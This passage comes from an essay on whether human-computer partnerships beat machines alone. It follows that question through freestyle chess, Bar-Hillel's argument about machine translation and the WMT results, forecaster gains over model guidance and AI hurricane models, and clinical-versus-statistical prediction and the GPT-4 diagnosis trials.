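The evidence for better engines is stronger. Regan evaluated the moves themselves, so he could detect good play even in drawn games, and his preliminary analysis of the 2014 games found no clear improvement from having a person on the team. Only about two-thirds of the games in that tournament were draws, so a better side had plenty of chances to win. The private engine's even score also suggests that people had little left to add. In 2017, Zipproth listed exceptions, including blocked positions and some endgames that engines misjudged, but thought they were too rare to matter much.

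Draws probably hid the last few points of the centaurs' advantage, after better engines had removed most of it. A direct test of whether any advantage remains would match centaurs against the same engines running alone on equal computers, with each pair playing both sides of several unbalanced openings. The recent correspondence event with unbalanced openings can't settle this, because every player has an engine and the opening may decide who wins.

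### Chess as a model for work

Economists took up Kasparov's lesson just as the advantage of human-engine teams was running out. In *Average Is Over* (2013), Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model of the future labour market, in which people who work well with machines would prosper even if they were not the best in their field. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee used it in *The Second Machine Age* to argue that people should race with machines instead of against them. Their book appeared in January 2014, a few weeks before the Freestyle Battle began.

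By November 2013, about two months after *Average Is Over* came out, Cowen doubted that centaurs had any major advantage over engines alone and thought they were unlikely to keep one for much longer. He was right, and his forecast is one of the few about centaurs that gave a rough date and can be checked.

The original story kept circulating without it. In 2016, the US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, spoke of "centaur warfighting". In 2017, Kasparov was still confident that a centaur with a suitable operator could beat the best engines. The 2018 essay *How To Become A Centaur* said, in the present tense, that a centaur "beats the solo computer", citing the 2005 tournament. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has since used the centaur period in chess as an analogy for programming, where he says a similar period may be brief.

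Chess has fixed rules, a board that both players can see in full, and only a few dozen legal moves in a typical position. These features probably helped engines catch up with centaurs sooner than machines will catch up with human-machine teams in messier jobs. People who dislike how the centaur period ended sometimes cite them to argue that chess is a poor guide to other work. But chess had the same features in 2005, when the amateurs won, so anyone who rejects the ending as evidence about work for this reason must also reject the amateurs' victory.

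## Translation: the human editor of machine output

A sentence has many good translations and there is no definitive way to score them, so people have to judge whether a machine's version is better than a translator's. Machine translation also produced the firmest forecast of a permanent partnership between humans and computers, which Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made in 1960. Eight years earlier, by his own account, he had probably been the only person in the world working more than half-time on the subject.

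### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to his survey, Bar-Hillel (1960) based his argument on a children's story. Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." If "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, anyone who knows English picks the enclosure at once. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

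Grammar can't distinguish the two kinds of pen, because both are nouns. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had prompted much of the early research, thought that enough surrounding words would settle a word's meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true only for intelligent readers. They know that a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen and small enough to fit in a playpen, but computers had no dictionary that contained this knowledge. Neighbouring words could even mislead a computer. A program that connects "pen" with "inkstand" will correctly translate "The pen was in the inkstand" but mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen".

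Colleagues asked why nobody could simply give the machine the knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopaedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when needed rather than storing them all, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inferences at the right moment.

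He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences came up, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he argued that as long as they came up sometimes, anyone promising the quality of a qualified translator would have to employ a human post-editor.

Bar-Hillel also warned against mistaking early progress for near-completion. A 20-word Russian sentence might initially allow tens of thousands of combinations of English words. If a program leaves four words undecided, with three options each, 3⁴ = 81 combinations remain. A fifth of the words are still unresolved, even though the number of combinations has fallen sharply. He estimated that the methods of 1960 left at least five or six words unresolved.

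### The post-editor's job

Bar-Hillel recommended a partnership in which the machine would print several renderings wherever it could not resolve an ambiguity, even if the result was ungrammatical, and the editor would choose among them. He wanted a single smooth sentence only when it was about as reliable as an average translator's. He particularly disliked programs that always used the most frequent rendering. If 5% of the sentences in a fluent text were wrong, readers might not be able to tell which ones.

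He expected people to keep reducing the editor's share of the work as machines became cheaper and human time more expensive, but saw no good reason to think it would reach zero. He also thought commercial translation centres of this kind had a serious chance of becoming practical with the computers then arriving.

This short-term forecast did badly. In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to examine the field. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), found that raw machine output was mostly decipherable but slow to read and sometimes wrong, and that post-edited output was sometimes wrong too. After eight years of work, researchers at Georgetown University had still needed post-editing to get useful output. According to the chapter *The Present State of Machine Translation*, the edited version took slightly longer than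 ordinary human translation and cost more. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the committee thought raw output was substantially cheaper than human translation, but that editing made it more expensive than many satisfactory human translations.

ALPAC also asked 23 translators to time themselves translating and post-editing. Eight found post-editing harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six found it about the same. So the partnership Bar-Hillel had proposed as the realistic alternative to full automation was not yet worth paying for. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, credits the report with ending substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years.

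### Kay's translator in charge

In *The Proper Place of Men and Machines in Language Translation* (1980), Martin Kay, a computational linguist at Xerox PARC, proposed a "translator's amanuensis", a word processor with a few features for translators. It would look up words, keep track of recurring phrases and gradually take over the parts of the translation it could do reliably. The translator would be in charge from the first sentence, instead of correcting the machine's finished output as a post-editor did.

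The timing of the human's decisions matters because choices within a passage depend on one another. If the program misreads an ambiguous word early on, it may misread the next three sentences to fit. A translator who settles the word when it first appears prevents those errors, while a post-editor has to find and repair each one.

Kay thought that full automation had no chance of meeting the growing demand for translation, but that gradual improvements to the amanuensis "could eventually lead to the original goal of machine translation". He was therefore closer to Licklider, who expected a temporary partnership, than to Bar-Hillel. His plan also described well how many translators would work over the next few decades. From the 1990s, many professionals used translation memories, programs that retrieve a translator's past translations of similar sentences for the translator to accept, change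 or ignore.

### Where Bar-Hillel's argument failed

In a later survey, *Machine Translation* (1997), Kay wrote that the field had changed remarkably little since the fifties. The only major new lines of work used existing translations as a source for new ones, and these proved to be the important ones. The systems that followed were built without a hand-made encyclopaedia. Statistical systems learned from millions of sentences that people had already translated. Neural networks replaced them from about 2016, and today's large language models learn from much of what people have put online.

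Bar-Hillel held that choosing the right meaning of "pen" takes knowledge of the world. A later test of the same ability, the Winograd Schema Challenge, includes a sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. In 2019 a language model with extra training on similar puzzles got about 90% of them right. But researchers found that some of the answers could be guessed from word associations, so the score doesn't prove that the model had learned how big things are.

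Bar-Hillel was right that the task needs knowledge of sizes if the model learned something about them from text, but he was wrong about those sentences if it used only associations. Either way, he was wrong to assume that someone would have to compile the knowledge for the machine. People had already written much of it down for other reasons, mostly without noticing. Dreyfus, who made a similar argument about language in 1965, also had rule-based programs in mind.

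Even if some sentences were beyond any machine, it wouldn't follow that a machine needs a post-editor to match a human translator. Bar-Hillel said he was comparing the machine with an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. Suppose one sentence in 100 needs knowledge of the world, and the machine gets all of these wrong, along with one other sentence in 100. It would still be more accurate than a translator who gets three in 100 wrong.

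Bar-Hillel left one exception in the 1960 survey, where he wrote that he did not believe machines unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would ever consistently translate well. Modern systems learn, so they are consistent with that statement, but they contradict the prediction in Bar-Hillel (1962) that the quality of fully autonomous translation would "never approach" that of qualified translators, even for scientific texts. They also choose words by probability, an approach much like the one he had advised against.

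### From the 2018 parity claim to the 2025 results

In March 2018 Microsoft researchers prematurely claimed that their system had matched human translators on Chinese news translated into English. Their judges had scored one sentence at a time. When Samuel Läubli and colleagues showed professional translators whole articles, the professionals preferred the human versions. Antonio Toral and colleagues found that half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, which made them easier for the machine.

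The annual evaluation by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) now avoids both problems. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used whole documents that people had originally written in the source language, and chose difficult news, speech and social media texts. Professional agencies supplied the human translations. Annotators, most of them translators or linguists, marked minor and major errors and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. For two language pairs, marked with an asterisk below, they classified the errors instead, and the score is a penalty, so 0 is best. A range of ranks means the data could not separate the human translation from its neighbours.

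| Translation | Human | Best machine | Human's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 1 |
| Japanese to Chinese* | −3.5 | −4.4 | 1 |
| English to Korean* | −1.9 | −2.5 | 1–3 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 2 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2–3 |
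| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3–4 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 4–6 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 5–8 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 6 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 9–12 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 |

At least one machine beat the human translation in 9 of the 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat it in 10. The Maasai result means little, since the annotators considered even the human version almost worthless.

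These results compare machines with one agency's work, not with the best available translator. A different sponsor paid for each language. The human Russian version got the lowest average score of any reference that Kocmi and colleagues checked automatically, so it may have been a weak translation. One annotator judged all the Czech to German entries, and another judged all the English to Czech ones.

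The result also depends on the scoring method. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rescore 97 of the English to Japanese passages with up to four translations side by side. Annotators agreed most with one another when they saw three at once. In that arrangement, the human translation came third with 81.3, behind Gemini at 83.2 and a system called Algharb at 82.6. The gaps are small, but the human translation no longer looks clearly better for Japanese.

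Human translations ranked first more often a few years earlier. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, re-examined the WMT evaluations in which annotators had classified every error. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 and in none of three in 2024. The 2025 results cover more languages and are more mixed, so they don't show a steady decline in the human lead. They do show that machines can sometimes reach the level of professional translators.

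In 2026 the organisers changed how human references were made, encouraging the people who prepared them to post-edit machine output (WMT, 2026). For ten language pairs that had no human reference, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) built substitutes by having software choose among the outputs of seven models. Human annotators rated these substitutes as highly as the strongest systems when the software chose a leading model's output, and up to 17 points lower when it didn't.

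Kanojia and colleagues also ran into the danger of fluent but wrong text that Bar-Hillel had described. Their first selection method relied on programs that estimate translation quality. For 54 of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, it chose text in another language, nearly always Russian, because the programs scored good Russian above correct Kazakh. A person would have noticed the error immediately, but a simple language detector was enough to fix it.

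### Does editing still improve the result?

By the 2010s post-editing had overcome the problem ALPAC found. In a 2013 experiment, Spence Green, Jeffrey Heer and Christopher Manning had professionals translate from English into Arabic, French and German. Post-editing was faster than translating from scratch and produced better translations. In 2024 Zhongtao Liu and colleagues at Google compared 11 ways of producing a translation, using people, machines or both. Some combinations matched or beat people working without machines, and some reached top quality at about 60% of the usual cost.

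Both results show that the machine helps the translator, but there is less evidence that the edited text beats the raw output of the best machine. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to rank the 2026 entries. Post-edited human translations had an average rank of 1.3, better than any machine, while human translations from scratch averaged 13.3, around the middle of the table.

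The ranking could mean a person improving a good draft now produces the best translations available. But post-edited text stays close to the structure of the original, and a language model acting as judge may score this closeness higher than a translator's freer choices. The ranking used no human judgments, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

An editor, human or machine, can also make a good draft worse. When Kanojia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 edit the translations their software had selected, it rewrote more than 99% of the documents. The edited translations kept 84% of the original's checkable details, such as numbers, down from 86% before editing. When they told GPT-5.5 to change as little as possible, the share rose to 91%.

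Editors are most likely to help where they know something the machine doesn't, such as a client's preferred terms or what a speaker meant by an unclear remark. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that, in a contest on translating scientific texts from English to Turkish, models were still well behind human experts at following expert terminology. A skilled editor with such knowledge probably still improves on the best machines' output. For routine text in a major language, nobody seems to have shown that editors improve on the strongest systems of 2026, as rated by human judges.

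### Translators' jobs and pay

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts translators together with interpreters, expected their employment to grow 24% between 2020 and 2030. Its projection for 2024 to 2034 was 2%. Their median pay rose 15%, from $51,830 in May 2019 to $59,440 in May 2024, while consumer prices rose about 23%. These pay figures exclude the self-employed, including many translators.

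Machine translation seems to explain some of the slowdown. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes of Oxford compared American regions between 2010 and 2023. They found that the number of translators grew by about 0.7 percentage points less for each additional percentage point of growth in Google Translate use. They estimated that the United States would have gained some 28,000 more translation jobs without it. Regions that adopted the software quickly may also have differed in other ways. But the estimate probably understates the current effect, because most of the period came before large language models.

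Freelancers report a sharper change. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to respond. Still, the figures are consistent with a market in which clients can get an acceptable draft for almost nothing and pay a person only to check it.

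### Courts, medicine and literature

American federal courts have had to use certified or otherwise qualified interpreters since 1978. US immigration authorities require the translator of a foreign-language document to certify that the English version is complete and accurate, and that they are competent to translate it. This rule doesn't forbid the translator from starting with a machine's draft, but it gives the authorities someone to hold responsible if the translation is false.

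In medicine, the worry is that patients can't tell when a fluent translation is wrong. In 2019 Elaine Khoong and colleagues ran 100 sets of emergency-department discharge instructions through Google Translate and judged that 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could cause significant harm. Today's systems are much better but still make errors. A US health department rule issued in 2024 requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical texts.

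No such rule protects literary translators, who depend on publishers and readers wanting what they add. In the 2025 evaluation, machines scored higher on literary passages than on any other type of text. But Kocmi and colleagues had taken the English passages from a single amateur story, without selecting for difficulty, and they noted that error counts can miss an author's voice and a reader's enjoyment. Ana Guerberof-Arenas and Antonio Toral measured enjoyment directly in 2020, when they gave 88 Catalan readers a short story in a raw machine, post-edited or human translation. The human version was the most creative and readers found it the most engaging, but they enjoyed the post-edited one very slightly more. Readers' responses to those two versions were close enough that the differences could be chance, while the raw machine version did clearly worse than both.

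## Weather forecasting: what forecasters add to the computer models

A weather forecaster, like a post-editor, starts from a machine's draft. Anyone can check both the draft and the forecaster's revision against the weather that follows, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. American forecasters have published such checks since the 1960s, and many include the machine's score, which is needed to test for synergy.

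Two programs produce the draft forecast. The first, a physical model, starts with measurements of the atmosphere and solves the equations of its motion to calculate pressure, wind and temperature over the following days. Its output is coarse and contains regular errors. The second, a statistical program, can detect from past forecasts that the model is usually three degrees too warm for a particular valley, and subtract the difference. The US National Weather Service's main statistical program is Model Output Statistics (MOS), which had replaced an earlier method by 1973, according to Dallavalle and Dagostaro (2004). Meteorologists call the output *guidance*, and a forecaster either changes it or passes it on.

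### The man-machine mix

In *Man-Machine Mix in Applied Weather Forecasting in the 1970's* (1969), Leonard Snellman, head of scientific services in the Weather Bureau's Western Region, discussed the "man-machine mix", a forecast that a person prepared using computer output. In 1958, computer charts had begun to reach forecasters in time to be useful, and the accuracy of the national 30-hour pressure charts then rose sharply.

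Snellman expected the national centre's products to become almost entirely machine-made during the 1970s. He expected computers to make "only modest inroads" at local offices, because people would still have to adapt the guidance to local terrain and users' needs and watch the radar for small storms. Research at the time suggested that nobody could predict a single heavy shower precisely more than about 30 minutes ahead.

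Neither half of this forecast held up well. Model output statistics (MOS) guidance became routine in 1972, and local forecasters could soon issue it almost unchanged. But forecasters at the national centre were still drawing rain maps themselves in 2012.

Snellman's own figures already suggested that the human contribution might shrink. As the computer's pressure chart got better, people at the national centre improved on it less. Local forecasters made fewer large temperature errors than the centre's guidance, but their rain forecasts were only slightly better for the first 12 hours and no better after that.

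### Snellman's warning

In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), Snellman worried that a forecaster could now come to work, accept the guidance, put it into words and go home without using any meteorological knowledge. He called this slowly spreading habit "meteorological cancer". He thought managers encouraged it by criticising forecasters who departed from the guidance and were wrong but seldom praising those who departed from it and were right. Some managers also wanted to confine forecasters to the first few hours of the forecast. Six years before Bainbridge made her argument about operators, Snellman compared people who step in only for critical situations to athletes who never practise.

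His warning implied that final forecasts would keep improving along with the computer guidance if people stayed active at every lead time out to five days, and would get significantly worse if they didn't. He gave no date after which the computer would do better alone.

At that time, forecasters and computers together seemed to do better than either alone. Snellman estimated that computer guidance alone had become 10–20% better than forecasters alone, and that forecasters using the guidance were roughly 10% better than the guidance alone.

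Snellman also tried to fix the problem. From December 1975, his region sent its offices a weekly table that ranked them by how much they improved on MOS's rain probabilities. The forecasters' lead over MOS had been narrowing, but it widened that winter. Snellman credited the competition, though the change could have been luck, since he had only one winter of results and no comparison group. The national charts had stopped improving after 1969, and he admitted that forecasters might have either stopped trying or reached the limit of what they could add.

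Airport forecasts gave Snellman a better argument. When the cloud base fell below 1,000 feet, forecasters had predicted it 28% of the time and MOS 11%. For visibility below three miles, the figures were about a third and 13%. The official scoring system rated the two about equal, but Snellman thought it gave too little weight to dangerous conditions. His percentages leave out false alarms, however, and a forecaster can catch more fog simply by predicting it more often.

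### Averages catch up with forecasters

Forecasters later had guidance from several models, and part of their skill was deciding which to trust. A program can avoid that decision by averaging the models' forecasts. If three models make independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error of their average is about 58% as large (1/√3). Real models share data and methods, so the gain is smaller, but averaging requires no judgement about the day's weather.

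Mass and Baars (2005), in *The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts*, compared averaged Model Output Statistics (MOS) guidance with the official temperature and rain forecasts at 29 American locations. The averaged guidance was at least as accurate as the official forecasts at nearly all of them. Forecasters did best relative to the guidance on the first day and when temperatures were far from normal.

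In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) describe a similar test of the national centre's own forecasters. They scored rain forecasts with the *threat score*, which is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, and temperature forecasts by average error.

| Human forecast | Machine forecast | Human gain |
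|---|---|---|
| An inch or more of rain, day 1 | Two American physical models | 20–40% |
| An inch or more of rain, day 1 | European physical model | 5–15% |
| An inch or more of rain, days 1 and 3 | Corrected average of many model runs | None detectable in 2012 |
| Three inches or more, day 1 | American global and European models | Significant in 2012 |
| Three inches or more, day 3 | The same models and the corrected average | None detectable |
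| Maximum temperature, days 3–7 | MOS issued four hours later | 4–5% |
| Maximum temperature, changed by at least 8°F (4.4°C) | MOS | About 15% |
| Maximum temperature, days 5–7 | Corrected average of European model runs | Negative |

Whether forecasters outperform the computer depends more on which program they are compared with than on the type of weather. They kept their lead over the main American global model in predicting rain. At its usual rate of improvement, the model would have needed about 13 years to reach their 2012 score, and an earlier study had put the gap at 14 years in 2001. But forecasters had no lead over a program that averaged the models and corrected their regular errors, even for three inches of rain. Some of their lead over single models also came from timing, since they issued their first-day rain forecasts three to seven hours after the model output arrived.

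These results give little support to Snellman's fear that forecasters would lose their judgement. When forecasters made large changes to MOS temperatures, the changes were usually in the right direction. This is good evidence that they could still recognise a bad forecast 35 years after his warning, although MOS was not the best guidance available by then.

Forecasts kept improving even as the forecasters' margin over the guidance shrank over three decades. By 2012 a seven-day forecast of maximum temperature was as accurate as a three-day forecast had been in the late 1980s. The forecasters' margin had recovered a little, to about 5%, in the last few years. This shows that forecasts can improve a great deal while people contribute a smaller share of their accuracy, though it doesn't strictly refute Snellman, because the forecasters never withdrew.

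Local offices now share a starting point, the National Blend of Models, which combines and corrects the output of many models. UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, dates the project to a 2013 report that found inconsistencies between neighbouring offices' forecasts. Mass (2024) complains that Weather Service forecasters lean heavily on the blend and that private companies forecast better on average. His complaint resembles Snellman's, but he attributes the companies' lead to more sophisticated statistics and more inputs. If he is right, the Weather Service would gain more from improving the blend than from having forecasters edit it more.

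For routine temperature and rain forecasts, the period of synergy lasted from about 1958 until sometime in the 2000s, several times longer than in chess. The end date is uncertain because it depends on when someone first compared forecasters with an average of several models instead of a single model.

### AI models and the 2025 hurricane season

AI weather models also start from current conditions, but they apply patterns learned from decades of reconstructed past weather instead of solving the equations. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the AI version of the main American global model uses about 0.3% of the original's computing power.

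The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) first used such models in its daily work in 2025, including one that Google DeepMind had developed with the NHC's help. Every six hours during a storm, NHC forecasters issue an official forecast of the storm's track and maximum winds. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares these with the models' forecasts for the same storms and times. The table gives average track errors in nautical miles.

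| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: European physical model | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: European physical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 37.8 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 35.1 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 65.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 54.0 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 71.0 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 126.2 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 99.8 |
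| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 136.1 |

DeepMind's error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's at three days in the Atlantic, and 27% smaller at four days in the eastern Pacific. Cangialosi and colleagues describe the Atlantic lead as slight, perhaps because they plot *skill*, the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a simple baseline. At three days the baseline was off by 293.5 miles, which gives the official forecast a skill of 72% and DeepMind 77%. The five-point difference is nearly a fifth of the 28% of baseline error that remained in the official forecast.

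The forecasters beat the European model at every lead time in the table, but they had much less of an advantage over programs that combine several models. From 2023 to 2025, their Atlantic track forecasts were about as good as the best of these combinations, so they were probably adding little to track accuracy even before DeepMind's model arrived. Their 2024 forecasts set Atlantic accuracy records at every lead time (Cangialosi and Martinez 2025, *Forecast Verification Report*), but their errors had fallen largely because the computer guidance had improved.

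Forecasters did better on wind speed. In the eastern Pacific their error was smaller than DeepMind's at every lead time, for example 10.5 knots against 12.9 at three days. In the Atlantic the errors were close, and at three days both were 14.6 knots. Forecasters also did better than the other guidance at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. They correctly predicted more of these episodes, and their score was still higher after counting false alarms. That comparison covers 2023 to 2025, but DeepMind's model was available only for the 2025 season.

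### The 2026 season

Forecasters could see DeepMind's output in 2025, so they could have matched its track accuracy by copying it. But the model had no record yet, so they couldn't have known in advance that it deserved so much trust. The next season was a fairer test of whether they would learn to trust it.

Forecasters so far haven't closed the gap with DeepMind's AI model in predicting hurricane tracks. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) published figures by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, for the Atlantic and Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's track errors at five days were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts, while its wind speed errors were about the same. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reported that DeepMind was still ahead on track in mid-October.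 These figures are preliminary. The Atlantic produced only ten named storms and one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), though the Pacific had a record number of storms.

Forecasters accept some of the gap deliberately. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth every six hours, and officials can't keep reversing an evacuation, so forecasters adjust the official track gradually, at some loss of accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecast had the smaller average error, but its track jumped around, and Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. A program could provide some of this steadiness by averaging each new run with earlier ones.

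The one Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, shows how hard it can be to choose among models. Meszaros (2026) recounts in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that physical models at first predicted landfall in southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore in the Panhandle. A forecaster who weighted the models equally would have done worse than one who always followed DeepMind's, a rule that would have worked well for track forecasts through most of two seasons.

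It would be a bad rule for AI models in general. The European centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025 but was worse than a simple climate average at predicting wind speed, so forecasters had to know to ignore its wind forecasts. In August 2026 its developers added a statistical correction to the single-run version, which cut the error to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 storms. Once again, a program could correct a regular error that people had learned to allow for.

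### Warnings and advice

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett is asked whether AI will replace hurricane forecasters and answers with "a resounding 'no'". He argues that experts must test the growing number of models, make sense of their disagreements and explain the risk to the public. He also says that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, which was not true of track forecasts in 2025. He is surely right that no model will ever be perfect, but imperfect models need human editors only if the editors improve the forecasts.

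The case for keeping forecasters depends more on the rest of their work. They issue warnings, estimate the chance that a storm will form, and advise emergency services. Some of this work has been scored. In 2025 NHC forecasters made 664 estimates of the chance that a disturbance in the Atlantic would become a tropical cyclone. Their two-day estimates were generally well calibrated: when they gave a 30% chance, a cyclone formed about 30% of the time. When they gave a low chance over seven days, cyclones formed more often than they had estimated. The scores show that forecasters are good at this task, but Cangialosi and colleagues don't compare them with a program's, so they don't show whether a program could do it as well.

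Track forecasts are also more accurate while US coastal warnings are in effect, but the NHC attributes this mainly to extra measurements, such as those from aircraft flying into the storm. The Weather Prediction Center lists a 2021 study that verified its excessive rainfall outlooks and a 2022 paper on developing flood advice with emergency managers.

Advice is harder to score than a forecast, because its purpose is a better decision. A county might evacuate in time because a forecaster explained the danger well, even if the predicted track was 20 miles off. To measure the effect of advice, researchers would have to compare the decisions of officials briefed by a forecaster with those of officials given only automated forecasts and explanations. They could use simulated storms, since nobody could reasonably withhold a briefing during a real hurricane.

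## Medicine: doctors and diagnostic programs

Psychologists were comparing human judgement with formulas several years before weather forecasters had useful computer guidance. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of a simple statistical rule. The predictions included which students would pass a course, which parolees would reoffend and which psychiatric patients would recover. In all but one study, the rule did about as well as the professionals or better.

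Meehl also gave the best-known argument for keeping a person involved. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. A sensible person who then learned that the professor had just broken a leg would disregard the formula. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data behind it. Licklider used similar reasoning in 1960 when he left very improbable situations to people.

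Campagner and colleagues interpret their condition for human correction to mean that looking for "broken legs", the rare facts a formula leaves out, helps only if people find real ones more often than they imagine false ones. Meehl doubted that clinicians could do this, and in 1957 he advised those who had a formula to overrule it very rarely.

### When clinicians could overrule the formula

In 1966, Jack Sawyer reviewed 45 studies, including some in which clinicians saw a formula's prediction and could change it. Letting clinicians make changes generally worked less well than having a formula combine all the information. Sawyer suggested that clinicians could contribute most by recording their impressions as ratings, which the formula would combine with the other information.

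In a 1984 experiment that shows the usual pattern, Dana Leli and Susan Filskov asked clinicians to identify progressive brain damage from test scores. A statistical rule was right in 83% of cases, experienced clinicians in 58% and inexperienced ones in 63%. When the clinicians could also see the rule's answer, the experienced group rose to 75% and the inexperienced group to 68%, but both groups would have done better by copying the rule's answer every time.

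William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies in psychology and medicine that compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's. The formula was clearly better in 63 and the clinicians in 8, with little difference in the rest. Clinicians' experience did not close the gap. Grove and Meehl had earlier attributed the eight exceptions partly to chance and partly to clinicians having more information than the formula. Extra information of the kind in Meehl's broken-leg example may well explain some of the exceptions, but such cases were not common enough to change the overall result.

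### Three forecasts of partnership

Doctors who wrote about computers mostly expected a partnership. In 1970 William Schwartz, a professor of medicine at Tufts University, forecast in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the computer would become an extension of the physician's intellect. It would follow the patient's history and test results, suggest likely diagnoses and recommend treatment. He thought this could make health care fundamentally different by 2000. But he also expected computers to largely replace some of the physician's intellectual work. By 2000 computers had greatly changed medical records and scanning, but few doctors consulted one about a diagnosis.

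Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie, who had built diagnostic programs at the University of Pittsburgh, argued in 1990 that doctors should not use such a program as a "Greek Oracle", typing in the findings and waiting for a verdict. They wrote that the doctor knows the patient better than the program does, and should therefore direct it and ignore its irrelevant suggestions.

In 2009 Charles Friedman, a specialist in medical computing, proposed a "fundamental theorem" for his field: a person working with an information resource does better than the same person without it. He intended it as a standard for designers to meet and did not prove it. He said it could hold only if the resource provided information that its users did not already have. The theorem sets a test for augmentation but not for synergy, because it does not compare the person and computer together with the computer alone.

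That omission mattered little at the time. In 1999 Friedman and colleagues had tested two diagnostic programs, one of them Miller and Masarie's, on 216 doctors and senior medical students. Their lists of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 39.5% of cases before they used a program and 45.4% afterwards. The programs depended on a doctor to select and enter the findings, so a hospital could not have replaced its doctors with them.

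### Fifty doctors and GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes the first widely noted trial in which a language model did better alone than doctors with its help. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. The graders did not know who had written each answer.

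The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had it could have gained about 16 points by copying good answers from it.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers tested the model. They had refined their instructions to GPT-4 in advance, while the doctors had to write their own, and 14 of the 50 doctors had used such a model at most once. The final diagnosis was worth only 2 of the 19 points per case. Most of the rest were for setting out the evidence in full, which a language model does readily but a doctor with ten minutes per case may not. In addition, someone had already examined the patient and written up the relevant findings.

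### Later trials of diagnosis

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of cases and scoring but changed how doctors worked with GPT-4. Some doctors saw its analysis first, while others answered first and then received a comparison of their answer with GPT-4's. Both groups did clearly better than doctors using ordinary references. However, the transcripts suggested that GPT-4's second opinion was not fully independent, because it sometimes took account of the doctor's answer before forming its own, despite instructions not to.

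Training doctors in AI may help too. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in which all the doctors had taken a course on AI. Those with access to a language model scored nearly 29 points higher than those without.

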